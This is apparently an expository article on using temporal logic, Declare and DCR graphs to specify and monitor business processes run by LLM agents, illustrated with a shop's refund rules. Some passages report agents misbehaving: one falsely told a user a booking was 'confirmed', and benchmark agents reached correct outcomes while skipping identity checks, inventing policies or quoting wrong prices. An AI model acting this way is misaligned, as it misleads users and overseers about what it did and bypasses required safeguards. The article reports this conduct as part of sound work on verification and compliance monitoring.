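# Temporal logic and process specifications for verifying autonomous agents in business workflows

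## Business processes, agents and the traces they leave

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for statements about order in time, such as that one step must come before another, that something must eventually happen, or that something must never happen. Engineers use it to specify what a program may do, then check the program against that specification with software. Business process researchers apply the same method to administrative work such as reimbursing travel or refunding customers, where many of the rules concern order. Process languages such as Declare build on temporal logic.

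*Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues, 2026) starts from a common textbook definition of a business process as a group of coordinated activities that achieve a business goal. An agent is a person or program that chooses which of those activities comes next. For a long time, agents were mostly people, since the software followed routes that somebody had drawn up in advance. Organisations now also deploy LLM agents, in which a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) reads the situation as text and picks the next step by calling a tool, such as a function that issues a bank transfer. The research manifesto *Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026) warns that such agents may break compliance rules and that their behaviour is hard to test and debug.

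### A refund process and its five rules

An online shop might handle refund requests through seven activities. The shop *receives* a request and *authenticates* the requester, confirming that they placed the order. Someone *assesses* the claim against the refund policy, and a manager may have to *approve* it. The shop then *pays* or *rejects* the claim, and finally *closes* the case.

Authentication and assessment can happen in either order, since a clerk can look at the return policy while the identity check is still running. Once both are complete, the shop rejects the request, pays it, or gets the manager's approval and then pays. Five rules apply:

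- R1: No payment happens before authentication.
- R2: Every received request eventually leads to a payment or a rejection.
- R3: No case contains both a payment and a rejection.
- R4: From every point that a case can reach, closing it remains possible.
- R5: A payment above 500 euros needs earlier approval by someone other than the assessor.

### Events, traces and logs

One execution of the process, here the handling of one request, is a case. Whenever an activity occurs, the computer system involved records an event. Most tools for process mining, the analysis of processes from their records, need at least three things about each event, according to van der Aalst, in *Process Mining*: the case, the activity and the time. Other attributes are optional, though R5 could not do without two of them. An event log is a collection of such records. A morning at the shop might leave this one:

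| Case | Activity | Time | Who | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | receive | 09:02 | customer | €80 |
| 102 | receive | 09:05 | customer | €640 |
| 101 | authenticate | 09:06 | LLM agent | |
| 101 | assess | 09:08 | LLM agent | |
| 102 | assess | 09:11 | LLM agent | |
| 101 | pay | 09:12 | LLM agent | €80 |
| 102 | authenticate | 09:14 | LLM agent | |
| 101 | close | 09:15 | LLM agent | |
| 102 | approve | 09:40 | manager | |

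The rows of case 101, sorted by time, form its trace, ⟨receive, authenticate, assess, pay, close⟩. Case 102 is still open, and its trace so far is ⟨receive, assess, authenticate, approve⟩.

Sorting events this way can cause problems. Van der Aalst reports that in a widely used public log from a Dutch academic hospital, 85% of the events carry the same timestamp as the event before, because many entries record only the date. If the shop's log were like that, nobody could tell whether authentication or payment came first when both happened on the same day, so R1 could not be checked. Assigning each event to a single case can also distort counts. If a manager approves ten refunds with one click, the log has to hold ten copies of that approval, and anyone counting approvals will count ten instead of one.

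The source of the record also matters with LLM agents. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that told its user a flight booking was complete and added both flights to the user's calendar as "confirmed" without ever verifying the booking. A trace used for checking should therefore come from the tools that did the work, because the agent's own messages are at best evidence of what it told people.

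### From a diagram to a graph of states

*Business Process Model and Notation* (2014), or BPMN, is the de facto standard for drawing processes. It is a flowchart-like notation from the Object Management Group, an industry consortium. Boxes stand for activities and arrows show their order. Diamonds, called gateways, mark where the flow splits or joins. A diamond with a × lets the case continue along only one branch, and a diamond with a + starts all branches at once or waits for all of them to finish.

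We can picture the diagram running as a token moving along its arrows. An early draft of the Object Management Group's specification explains the behaviour of a process this way. Petri nets, which Carl Adam Petri proposed in 1962, make the idea exact. A Petri net has places (circles), which can hold tokens, and transitions (squares), which here represent activities. A transition is enabled when each of its input places holds a token. When it fires, it removes one token from each input place and adds one to each output place. The distribution of tokens over places at a given moment is called a marking, and it determines the state of the case.

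In a net for the refund process, *receive* takes the single token from the start place and produces two, one waiting for authentication and one waiting for assessment. *Authenticate* and *assess* each move their own token forward, in either order. Once both tokens have moved, *reject*, *pay* and *approve* all become enabled. They need the same two tokens, so whichever fires first disables the others. This is how a Petri net expresses a choice. After *approve*, a second transition, also labelled *pay*, becomes enabled. Either payment or the rejection leaves one token in a "settled" place, and *close* moves it to the end. van der Aalst's *Business Process Management as the “Killer App” for Petri Nets* gives a larger net for compensation requests that similarly ends in payment or rejection.

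This net can reach eight markings: the start, both checks outstanding, only authentication complete, only assessment complete, both complete, approved, settled, and closed. Drawing an arrow wherever a transition leads from one marking to another, and labelling it with the activity, produces a transition system, here with ten arrows and six routes from start to end. Questions about the process can then be answered by examining paths in this graph. R1, for example, requires that no path reach an arrow labelled *pay* without first passing one labelled *authenticate*, and the graph is small enough to see that none does.

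BPMN diagrams must first be translated into Petri nets, and later work usually cites the translation by Dijkman, Dumas and Ouyang. *Extracting ODRL Policies from Business Process Models* (2026) describes it as a modular mapping that covers tasks, gateways, events and sub-processes, and notes that it also exposed deficiencies in the BPMN standard's informal account of its symbols. According to *String Diagrams for Process Mining* (2026), the reachable markings of the resulting net are the valid token states of the diagram.

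Tokens in the plain net carry no data, such as amounts or names, so a refund of 8,000 euros can take the same direct route from assessment to payment as one of 80 euros. R5 therefore requires a model that includes data.

### What changes when an agent picks the next step

In a conventional system, a program called a workflow engine drives the case. Van der Aalst describes the engine as basically playing the "token game". When someone completes an activity, the engine updates the marking and offers only the activities that are now enabled. At a choice, a fixed rule chooses the route based on the data, for example by sending every amount above 500 euros to the manager. As long as all the work goes through the engine, a case can follow only the routes in the diagram.

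People already make strategic choices at some gateways that the process diagram shows as routing by data alone. In the travel-expense process that De Giacomo and colleagues analyse, a traveller marks a claim as either customer-facing, in which case an expense handler assesses the documents, or internal, in which case a manager decides. The process cannot verify the mark, so the traveller effectively chooses who reviews the claim. A traveller with good documents does better to choose the handler, whose goal is to approve well-documented claims.

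With an LLM agent, the route can depend on almost anything in the conversation. The software gives the model the shop's policy, the messages so far and a description of each tool. The model produces text, which may contain a tool call, such as *pay* with an order number and an amount. The software executes the call, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. It doesn't check calls against the process diagram unless somebody builds that in. If the agent has the six remaining activities as tools once a request has arrived, and the software executes every call it proposes, there are 6⁴ = 1,296 possible sequences of four calls. Only four of them are complete routes through the refund process. Good instructions make those four much more likely, but the others remain possible.

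Calvanese and colleagues distinguish automation, which executes a workflow exactly as specified, from autonomy within a "frame", where the agent chooses its own actions but must respect the constraints of the process. For the shop, R1 to R5 would be part of such a frame.

### When to check, and which rules allow it

A shop can check whether its rules are followed at three stages. Before deployment, model checking searches every state of a workflow model. The result holds for every run of that model, including runs that have never occurred, but it applies to the real system only if the agent cannot depart from the paths in the model. During a run, a monitor checks each event as it arrives, sometimes early enough to stop a payment. Afterwards, conformance checking compares the log of what actually happened with a model or a set of rules, but by then it is too late to stop a payment.

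How much each of these can find depends on the kind of rule. The definitions of these kinds still in use come from *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985), which builds on an informal distinction Leslie Lamport made in 1977. The paper treats a property $P$ as a set of runs, where a run is an infinite sequence of states. A run that terminates counts as repeating its last state forever.

A safety property stipulates that some "bad thing" never happens. If a run $\sigma$ violates it, there is an identifiable point $i$ at which the damage is beyond repair, so that no continuation $\beta$ of the first $i$ states can bring the run back into $P$:

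$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\; \forall \beta:\ \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

R1 is a safety property. Once the shop pays an unauthenticated customer, the case violates R1, and authenticating the customer later does not undo the violation.

A liveness property stipulates that some "good thing" eventually happens. Here no finite beginning $\alpha$ is ever beyond repair, because some continuation always satisfies the property:

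$$\forall \alpha\; \exists \beta:\ \alpha\beta \in P$$

R2 has this form and closely resembles the paper's example of "guaranteed service", in which every request for service is eventually satisfied. Even after a customer has waited six months, a decision could still come the next day, so a monitor watching an open case can never report that R2 has failed. But refund cases do end, and a closed case with neither a payment nor a rejection in its trace has broken R2. If the shop adds a fourteen-day deadline, the rule becomes a safety property, because the fifteenth day without a decision is an identifiable bad thing.

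Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property in their sense is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For instance, "the request stays open until someone decides it" combines the safety property that the request doesn't close before a decision with the liveness property that a decision eventually comes.

R3 and R5 are safety properties like R1. R4 does not fit the scheme, because a trace records only what happened in a case, not what else could have happened. Even if every case in a log ended properly, we cannot tell from the log whether closing was possible at every point. Checking R4 requires the graph of states. R4 is related to soundness, a standard correctness condition for workflow models.

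### Two refunds with the same ending

Suppose two customers each ask for 80 euros back, each is entitled to the money, and each gets it. The traces are:

- ⟨receive, authenticate, assess, pay, close⟩
- ⟨receive, assess, pay, close⟩

Both traces end with the same order, refund and bank records, but in the second the agent never checked who was asking. The person happened to be the real customer, though the same four steps would also have paid an impostor. A test that looks only at the final records passes both traces, even though the second violates R1 at its third event.

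Several well-known tests of LLM agents look mainly at the final result. The benchmark τ²-bench puts agents through simulated customer-service conversations and gives a reward of 1 if the final database and the agent's closing message match a reference answer. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) used a language model to extract the procedural rules from the agents' instructions and then judge 424 traces against them. Of the 58 traces in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, earned the full reward, 48 broke at least one rule. By far the most common breach across that model's traces was harmless: writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbade. OpenAI's o4-mini committed a more serious breach in seven instances, when it changed an account without verifying the customer's identity, which is R1's violation in another setting.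 The other two models in the study never did this, although all three had similar overall scores.

Newer models showed the same gap on the retail and airline tasks of the benchmark's earlier version. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call a success "corrupt" if the task ends correctly but involves a violation along the way. Between 27% and 78% of successes were corrupt, with GPT-5 at the low end and Mistral-Large-3 at the high end. In retail, Mistral-Large-3 scored 68% and Kimi-K2-Thinking 61% on the ordinary measure, but when only successes without violations counted, Mistral-Large-3 scored 16% and Kimi-K2-Thinking 27%. A language model did the judging here too, but the researchers checked all 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks by hand and confirmed about 94% of them.

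Rules about the order of tool calls would catch only some of these violations. In the airline cases, actions that broke the policy accounted for 24% to 35% of violations, depending on the model. Most of the others were in what the agent told the customer, such as an invented policy or a wrong price, which a log of only tool calls would not record.

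## Linear temporal logic for runs that end

Anyone who reads the trace can see that the agent paid the second refund without authenticating the customer. Software can find this violation only if somebody writes R1 as a formula, with an exact procedure for checking whether a trace satisfies it. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the usual language for such formulas. "Linear" means that a formula describes a single run, as a sequence of events without branches.

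Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, adapted linear temporal logic from tense logic, which philosophers had developed for phrases like "it will be the case that". One motive was to reason about operating systems, which do not normally halt. Since they can't be judged by their final output, Pnueli proposed judging them by whether every request eventually gets a response. R2 requires the same of the shop.

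The 1977 paper had two temporal operators, "eventually" and "always". It mentioned rules such as "whoever asks first is served first" but set them aside. *On the temporal analysis of fairness* (Gabbay, Pnueli and colleagues, 1980) added a third operator, "until", to deal with fairness problems of this kind.

### Formulas and positions

The smallest formulas are atomic propositions, such as *pay*, short for "pay happens now". In the refund traces exactly one of them is true at each position. Larger formulas follow this grammar, where $a$ is any atomic proposition:

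$$\varphi ::= a \mid \neg\varphi \mid \varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2 \mid \mathsf{X}\,\varphi \mid \varphi_1\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi_2$$

The symbols ¬ and ∧ mean "not" and "and", X means "next" and U means "until". Let $\pi$ be a trace with positions 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let $\pi_i$ be the set of propositions true at position $i$. We write $\pi,i \models \varphi$ for "φ holds at position $i$ of $\pi$". On an infinite trace the definition goes:

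$$
\begin{aligned}
\pi,i &\models a &&\text{iff } a \in \pi_i\\
\pi,i &\models \neg\varphi &&\text{iff } \varphi \text{ does not hold at } i\\
\pi,i &\models \varphi_1\wedge\varphi_2 &&\text{iff both hold at } i\\
\pi,i &\models \mathsf{X}\,\varphi &&\text{iff } \pi,i{+}1 \models \varphi\\
\pi,i &\models \varphi_1\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi_2 &&\text{iff for some } j \ge i,\ \pi,j\models\varphi_2,\\
& &&\text{and } \pi,k\models\varphi_1 \text{ whenever } i \le k < j
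\end{aligned}
$$

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at position 0. The remaining operators are abbreviations:

| Operator | Definition | Meaning at a position |
|---|---|---|
| F φ (eventually) | true U φ | φ holds now or at some later position |
| G φ (always) | ¬F¬φ | φ holds now and at every later position |
| φ W ψ (weak until) | (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ | φ holds until ψ does, or forever if ψ never does |

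Many papers draw X, F and G as a circle, a diamond and a box.

The two versions of "until" differ when the awaited event never happens. Suppose an agent rejects a request without authenticating anybody. It has paid nobody, so it has not broken R1, and "no payment W authentication" correctly holds. With U in place of W, the formula would fail because U requires authentication to happen. The notation varies, and in Wolper (1983), *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive*, plain U is the weak version. The paper that made the finite version of LTL standard defines "until" correctly but swaps its two arguments in the prose explanation.

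### What changes when the run ends

That paper is De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. Business process researchers were already applying variants of LTL to finite traces, but the AI literature had hardly discussed what difference this made. The logic, LTLf, keeps the grammar of LTL. Its traces stop at a position called $last$, and two clauses of the definition change accordingly:

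$$
\begin{aligned}
\pi,i &\models \mathsf{X}\,\varphi &&\text{iff } i < last \text{ and } \pi,i{+}1 \models \varphi\\
\pi,i &\models \varphi_1\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi_2 &&\text{iff for some } j \text{ with } i \le j \le last,\ \pi,j\models\varphi_2,\\
& &&\text{and } \pi,k\models\varphi_1 \text{ whenever } i \le k < j
\end{aligned}
$$

On a finite trace, X requires that a next event exist. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) gives the rule G(tool_call → X verify_output), which requires every tool call to be followed immediately by a check of its output. If the agent crashes right after a call, the trace ends there and violates the rule. To allow that run, the rule needs the weak next, N φ, defined as ¬X¬φ, which is true if there is no next event or if φ holds at the next event. X and N are equivalent on infinite traces because there is always a next event.

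The same clause lets us identify the last event in a trace. X true holds wherever another event follows, so ¬X true holds only at the last event. De Giacomo and Vardi abbreviate this formula as *Last*. The shop can write G(close → *Last*) to require that nothing happen after a case closes. On infinite traces *Last* is never true, so the same requirement would forbid closing any case.

On an infinite trace, G F p ("always eventually p") means that p happens infinitely often. On a finite trace, it means only that p holds at the last event. G requires F p to hold at every event, including the last, and since no event follows the last one, p must hold there. Conversely, if p holds at the last event, then F p holds at every event. F G p ("eventually always p") also means only that p holds at the last event.

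Some sets of rules also become impossible to satisfy when runs must end. For example, a chat policy might require that every agent message be followed by a later customer message, that every customer message be followed by a later agent message, and that the agent write at least once. An endless conversation can satisfy this policy, but a finite one cannot, because its last message has no reply. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali (2014) use a formula of this form in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces* to show how far the two logics differ.

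### R1 to R3 on two refunds

Three of the shop's five rules now have formulas:

- R1: (¬pay) W authenticate
- R2: G(receive → F(pay ∨ reject))
- R3: ¬(F pay ∧ F reject)

R4, about what remains possible, and R5, about amounts and names, are out of reach for LTL with these propositions.

We can evaluate a formula by working backwards from the last event. "Eventually φ" holds at a position if φ holds there or "eventually φ" holds at the next one. (¬pay) W authenticate holds at a position if authentication happens there. It also holds if the event there is not a payment and the formula holds at the next position, or there is no next position. The compliant refund gives:

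| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | receive | authenticate | assess | pay | close |
| (¬pay) W authenticate | true | true | false | false | true |
| F(pay ∨ reject) | true | true | true | true | false |
| receive → F(pay ∨ reject) | true | true | true | true | true |
| F pay | true | true | true | true | false |
| F reject | false | false | false | false | false |

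R1 holds because its row is true at position 0. R2 puts a G in front of the implication, so that row has to be true at every position, and it is. At position 4 nothing more will be paid or rejected, but *receive* is false there, which makes the implication true. R3 depends on the last two rows at position 0, where F pay is true and F reject is false, so the case does not contain both.

The refund without authentication gives:

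| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | receive | assess | pay | close |
| (¬pay) W authenticate | false | false | false | true |
| F(pay ∨ reject) | true | true | true | false |
| receive → F(pay ∨ reject) | true | true | true | true |
| F pay | true | true | true | false |
| F reject | false | false | false | false |

The payment makes R1's formula false at position 2. Neither earlier event is an authentication, so the formula is also false at positions 1 and 0, and R1 fails. R2 and R3 hold. An agent might break R3 by rejecting a claim and then paying it after the customer argues.

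### Looking back instead of forward

In the compliant refund, R1's formula is false at position 3, where the payment happens, even though authentication took place two events earlier. This does not affect the verdict on the trace, which comes from position 0. But a guard must allow or block a payment at position 3, and future operators cannot refer to earlier events.

Past operators do. De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues (2020), in *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, define them as mirror images of the future ones:

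- Y φ (before): there is a previous position, and φ held there.
- φ S ψ (since): ψ held now or earlier, and φ has held at every position after that, up to and including now.
- O φ (once): φ holds now or held at some earlier position.
- H φ (historically): φ holds now and held at every earlier position.

R1 becomes G(pay → O authenticate), which means that whenever a payment happens, an authentication has happened. At position 3 of the compliant refund, O authenticate is true because the authentication happened at position 1.

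People write access rules this way because the whole history is available when the agent proposes a call. A condition about the past can be decided then, whereas R2 depends on events still to come. For instance, the monitoring system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) can require that the agent has already called the authentication tool.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a policy language for tool calls built around three past operators: PREVIOUS, ONCE and SINCE. A rule's author can limit each operator to a time window, or to events that concern the same customer, conversation or order. Without such a limit, authenticating one customer could allow a payment to another. In simulated customer-service tasks with five Qwen models, the system stopped 1,702 calls, of which 411 lacked a required earlier event or came in the wrong order. In most of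 these 411, the agent had acted before authenticating the customer or reading the record concerned. Two rules stricter than the benchmark's own policy accounted for 164 of the 411, so not all of these calls were mistakes by the benchmark's standard.

A past event is easy to confuse with a present state. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* offers G(¬auth → ¬access) as a rule against unauthenticated data access. The rule works if *auth* is a state that stays true once the customer has logged in. If *auth* means "authentication happens now", the formula forbids every access, because only one event happens at a time.

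Past operators can also shorten a rule considerably. Suppose the shop wants a fresh authentication for each payment. In past form it needs one condition on payments, H(pay → Y((¬pay) S authenticate)), evaluated at the end of the trace: just before each payment, there had been an authentication and no payment since. The future form has to treat the first payment separately from the rest:

$$((\neg pay)\,\mathsf{W}\,authenticate)\ \wedge\ \mathsf{G}\big(pay \to \mathsf{N}((\neg pay)\,\mathsf{W}\,authenticate)\big)$$

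*Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* makes the same point with the example of a passenger who must buy a new ticket before every bus ride. Past operators are convenient but add no expressive power, because every pure-past formula has an equivalent in LTLf, though the known translations can make it enormously longer. If we read the trace from its last event to its first, "once" becomes "eventually" and "since" becomes "until". Sankar and colleagues use this reversal to define the meaning of their rules in an existing library for linear temporal logic.

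### An even number of approvals

LTLf has exactly the expressive power of first-order logic over finite traces. In that logic we can talk about positions, compare them in time and state which proposition holds at each. R1, for example, becomes

$$\forall x\,\big(pay(x) \to \exists y\,(y < x \wedge authenticate(y))\big)$$

Hans Kamp proved in 1968 that a logic with "until" and "since" has the same expressive power as first-order logic over a large class of linear orders. Jonathan Stavi extended the result to all linear orders by adding two more operators, and *A Proof of Stavi's Theorem* (Rabinovich, 2018) gives a simple proof of that extension. Gabbay, Pnueli and colleagues showed that "since" is unnecessary for sequences of separate steps, and De Giacomo and Vardi apply this result to finite traces.

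First-order logic cannot express "the trace contains an even number of approvals". A formula can require exactly two approvals, or either two or four, but each additional number makes it longer. For any LTLf formula, once a trace has enough approvals in a row, adding one more to that row does not change whether the formula is true, so the formula cannot distinguish even counts from odd ones.

This limit matters to a business that uses toggles. If one button both freezes and unfreezes an account, the account is frozen exactly when the button has been pressed an odd number of times. LTLf cannot express "no payment from a frozen account" using the button presses alone. A simple fix is to record the state, *frozen*, with each event, so that G(pay → ¬frozen) expresses the rule.

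De Giacomo and Vardi's own remedy is a stronger logic, linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf), which adds regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text. Its central construct is ⟨ρ⟩φ. It holds at a position if some stretch of the trace starting there matches the pattern ρ, and φ holds at the point that the stretch leads to. In a pattern, a plain condition such as *approve* matches one event, a semicolon means "followed by", a plus sign means "or", and a star means "any number of times, including none". A pattern can also contain a test, φ?, which checks φ without moving forward. An even number of approvals becomes

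$$\big\langle\big((\neg approve)^*;\,approve;\,(\neg approve)^*;\,approve\big)^*;\,(\neg approve)^*\big\rangle\, end$$

where *end*, an abbreviation from De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2014), *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring*, holds once no events remain. The inner pattern consumes approvals two at a time, so a trace with three of them leaves one over and does not match.

LDLf includes LTLf, with X φ written as ⟨true⟩φ and φ U ψ as ⟨(φ?; true)*⟩ψ. It can express exactly what regular expressions can, and its standard reasoning problems are in the same complexity class as those of LTLf. An author could also write plain regular expressions, as in *Sapien* (2026), a policy language for LLM agents that allows a call only if the history including that call could begin a sequence the policy allows. De Giacomo and Vardi object that regular expressions have no direct way to write "and" or "not",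 which makes separate rules such as R1 to R3 awkward to combine.

### Cases that stay open for years

A refund takes days, but a business customer's account may stay open for fifteen years with an agent handling requests throughout. Length alone does not rule out LTLf, which requires a run to end but does not limit how long it can be. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, state the usual assumption about business processes: every case eventually ends, but nobody knows when, and there is no maximum length.

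LTLf does not give a settled verdict before the trace ends. If we evaluate R2 on the account's trace so far, it is false whenever a request is waiting and true again after the next decision. Each answer is correct only if the account closes at that moment. Treating the trace as the start of an infinite run doesn't settle the verdict either. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) takes that approach to auditing LLM agents, with the example that every valid invoice must eventually be paid. Payment months later still complies, and because another invoice can always arrive, the verdict on the rule stays "not violated or satisfied yet".

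Rules about repetition work less well under the finite reading. Suppose the company wants the agent to keep rechecking the customer's credit and writes G F recheck. An agent that does no rechecks for fifteen years and then does one as the last event of the run satisfies the formula. The infinite reading is closer to what the company wants, but it also allows gaps of any finite length. A better rule ties the recheck to another event in the account, for instance by requiring a recheck between any two increases of the credit limit. This rule means the same thing whether or not the run ends.

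R1 to R3 give the wrong results if the shop treats the whole account as one case. A single authentication would satisfy R1 for every later payment. Two requests followed by a single payment would satisfy R2. R3 would forbid the shop from rejecting one of a customer's requests if it had paid another. These problems don't come from the choice between finite and infinite traces. The shop can fix all three by treating each request as its own case and including the request's number in its events.

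In *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management*, De Giacomo and colleagues use infinite traces even for processes that end, because they rely on earlier results about several agents reasoning strategically. Researchers have worked out those results for LTL but not yet for LTLf. Their travel-expense process reaches an *End* event that then repeats forever. They note that their results carry over to LTLf because every LTLf formula has an equivalent LTL formula, computable in polynomial time. They add that working directly in LTLf could make the constructions considerably simpler.

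Alpern and Schneider pad a finished trace by repeating its last state forever. This suits propositions about states, but with events it would turn a trace that ends in a payment into one with infinitely many payments. *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces* therefore pads the trace with steps in which a new proposition, *end*, is true and all others are false. In general, the formula must also be translated, but the paper gives an automatic test for formulas that don't need translation because they have the same truth value on the finite and padded traces.

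R1, R2 and R3 all pass, as do all but one of the standard Declare rule templates that the paper examines. The exception is the template that forbids one activity directly after another, because it uses the strong next. For example, "No payment directly after an assessment", written as G(assess → X ¬pay), is false on a finite trace that ends with an assessment, since no next event exists. On the padded trace, the formula is true because the next event is *end*, which is not a payment. Replacing X with N gives the intended rule in both cases.

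## Declare and other languages for process rules

The shop now has two kinds of description of its refund process. The Petri net defines every route a case can take. The formulas for R1 to R3 only rule out traces, so an agent may do anything they don't forbid. Process researchers call the net an imperative (or procedural) specification and the set of formulas a declarative one.

### Listing routes or setting limits

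After a request arrives, an agent could make 1,296 different sequences of four calls. Only four of these are complete routes through the net, but 466 satisfy R1 to R3. Some of the extra sequences are sensible. For example, the agent might check a doubtful identity twice, then reject the request without assessing it and close the case. But R1 to R3 also allow sequences that make no sense, such as rejecting the same request four times.

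*DECLARE* (Pesic, Schonenberg and van der Aalst, 2007) argues that imperative languages lead designers to specify too much. Suppose the only requirement is that two activities never occur in the same case, as in R3. The usual flowchart languages have no construct for this, so the designer has to add a decision step, fix when it happens and write a condition for each branch, none of which is in the requirement. *Declarative Event-Based Workflow as Distributed Dynamic Condition Response Graphs* (Hildebrandt and Mukkamala, 2011) gives an example from Danish hospitals. A doctor must sign the record after prescribing medicine and must not sign an empty record. If a designer draws this as "prescribe, then sign", the doctor can't write three prescriptions and sign once, although both rules allow it.

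Omissions have opposite effects in the two styles. If the designer of a net forgets a legitimate route, the workflow engine blocks it and somebody complains. If the author of a declarative specification forgets a rule, the agent can do the harm that the rule would have prevented, and no check reports it. For example, R1 to R3 allow an agent to pay the same refund twice.

Constraints can also describe the routes through a Petri net. *From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells* (2025) does this for nets that can always finish properly, using only three types of constraint.

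### Declare's templates

Pesic and colleagues built Declare as a prototype workflow system, and the name now usually refers to its constraint language. Each type of constraint is a template with a name, a temporal formula and a graphical symbol. The designer picks a template from a list and draws it between two activities, and doesn't need to read the formula. The original system used LTL, and current work uses LTLf, the version for finite traces, because cases end.

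In this table of eight common templates, *a* and *b* are the template's parameters and *c* is any other activity:

| Template | Formula | Satisfied by | Violated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| existence(a): a happens | F a | ⟨c, a⟩ | ⟨c⟩ |
| absence(a): a never happens | ¬F a | ⟨c⟩ | ⟨c, a⟩ |
| response(a, b): after every a, b eventually happens | G(a → F b) | ⟨a, a, c, b⟩ | ⟨a, b, a⟩ |
| precedence(a, b): no b before the first a | (¬b) W a | ⟨a, b, b⟩ | ⟨b, a⟩ |
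| succession(a, b): response and precedence together | G(a → F b) ∧ ((¬b) W a) | ⟨a, a, b⟩ | ⟨b, a, b⟩ |
| chain response(a, b): b comes directly after every a | G(a → X b) | ⟨a, b, c⟩ | ⟨a, c, b⟩ |
| responded existence(a, b): if a happens, b happens before or after it | F a → F b | ⟨b, a⟩ | ⟨a, c⟩ |
| not co-existence(a, b): a and b never share a case | ¬(F a ∧ F b) | ⟨a, a, c⟩ | ⟨b, c, a⟩ |

In Declare, R1 is written `precedence(authenticate, pay)` and R3 is written `not co-existence(pay, reject)`. R2 needs Branched Declare, an extension that allows a set of activities as a parameter, and is written `response(receive, {pay, reject})`. The rule that each payment needs a fresh authentication took a long formula in future operators, but Declare has a standard template for it, `alternate precedence(authenticate, pay)`.

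Published formulas for the same template sometimes differ. Chain precedence(a, b) requires an *a* directly before every *b*. *Time to Reason* (2026) writes it as G(X b → a). The trace ⟨b, c, a⟩ satisfies this formula because its only *b* comes first, so X b is false at every position. But Di Ciccio and Montali (2022) list this trace as a violation in *Declarative Process Specifications*. Chiariello, Fionda and colleagues (2024) fix the formula in *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* by adding ¬b, which forbids *b* as the first event.

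A trace can also satisfy a constraint because the constraint never applies to it. If the shop rejects every request for a month, its log complies fully with R1, because R1 applies only when a payment occurs. Declare researchers call the payment R1's activation and the required earlier authentication its target. Di Ciccio and Montali note that the formula alone doesn't determine which part is the activation. For example, response(a, b) is equivalent to "either *a* never happens, or some *b* happens after which *a* never does". They therefore have the person writing the constraint state the activation and target separately. A compliance report could then count only the cases with a payment.

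### Rules that forbid more together

Suppose the marketing department wants every paid customer to get a survey, and the privacy officer wants no survey after the shop has confirmed who the customer is, so that the answers stay anonymous. With R1, the shop now has:

- (¬pay) W authenticate
- G(pay → F survey)
- G(authenticate → ¬F survey)

None of these three rules forbids payment by itself, but a finished case that includes a payment can't satisfy all of them. A payment requires an earlier authentication and a later survey, and the privacy rule forbids a survey after authentication. Declare researchers would therefore call payment a dead activity. R2 still requires a decision, so an agent that obeys all the rules has to reject every refund.

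Di Ciccio and Montali give a similar example with four constraints and call such effects hidden dependencies. These are hard to spot in a diagram, but software can find them by testing whether a formula is satisfiable, meaning that at least one trace makes it true. Let Φ be all the constraints joined by "and". The specification is consistent if Φ is satisfiable. An activity *a* is dead if Φ ∧ F a is unsatisfiable. To test a formula, the software translates it into an automaton, a finite machine that reads a trace event by event. It then searches for a path from the automaton's initial state to an accepting one.

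Consistency alone is a weak test. The refund rules above pass it because a rejected request satisfies all of them. The two reply rules from the chat policy, response(agent message, customer message) and response(customer message, agent message), also pass, but only because a trace without messages satisfies both. The shop therefore has to check that each activity it expects to use can occur in some trace that satisfies the rules. The 2007 system by Pesic and colleagues included this check and reported a smallest set of constraints responsible for each dead activity.

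Redundancy can be checked the same way. A constraint φ adds nothing to the other constraints Φ′ if Φ′ ∧ ¬φ is unsatisfiable. For instance, if every payment needs an earlier approval and every approval needs an earlier authentication, then R1, which requires authentication before payment, is redundant. Deleting R1 may still be a mistake, because if the shop later drops the approval requirement for small refunds, nothing else will require authentication before those payments.

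### DCR graphs

Dynamic condition response graphs, or DCR graphs, are another prominent declarative language. Hildebrandt and Mukkamala based them on a workflow language that their industrial partner used. A DCR graph has a box for each event and four kinds of arrow between boxes:

- Condition: *b* cannot happen until *a* has happened.
- Response: when *a* happens, *b* becomes pending, which means that it still has to happen.
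- Exclusion: when *a* happens, *b* leaves the process.
- Inclusion: when *a* happens, *b* returns to the process.

The state of a case, again called a marking, consists of three sets: the events that have happened, those that are pending and those that are currently included. An event can happen if it is included and all of its included conditions have happened. A finite run is complete when no included event is pending.

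To express R1, the shop draws a condition from *authenticate* to *pay*. For R2 it draws responses from *receive* to both *pay* and *reject*, and for R3 it lets *pay* and *reject* exclude each other. The compliant refund then starts like this (*assess* has no arrows, so it changes nothing here):

| After | Pending | Excluded | Can payment happen next? | Can the case end here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
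| the start | none | none | no | yes |
| receive | pay, reject | none | no | no |
| authenticate | pay, reject | none | yes | no |
| pay | reject | reject | yes | yes |

A request makes both outcomes pending, although the shop wants only one of them. The payment excludes the rejection, which stays pending but no longer has to happen.

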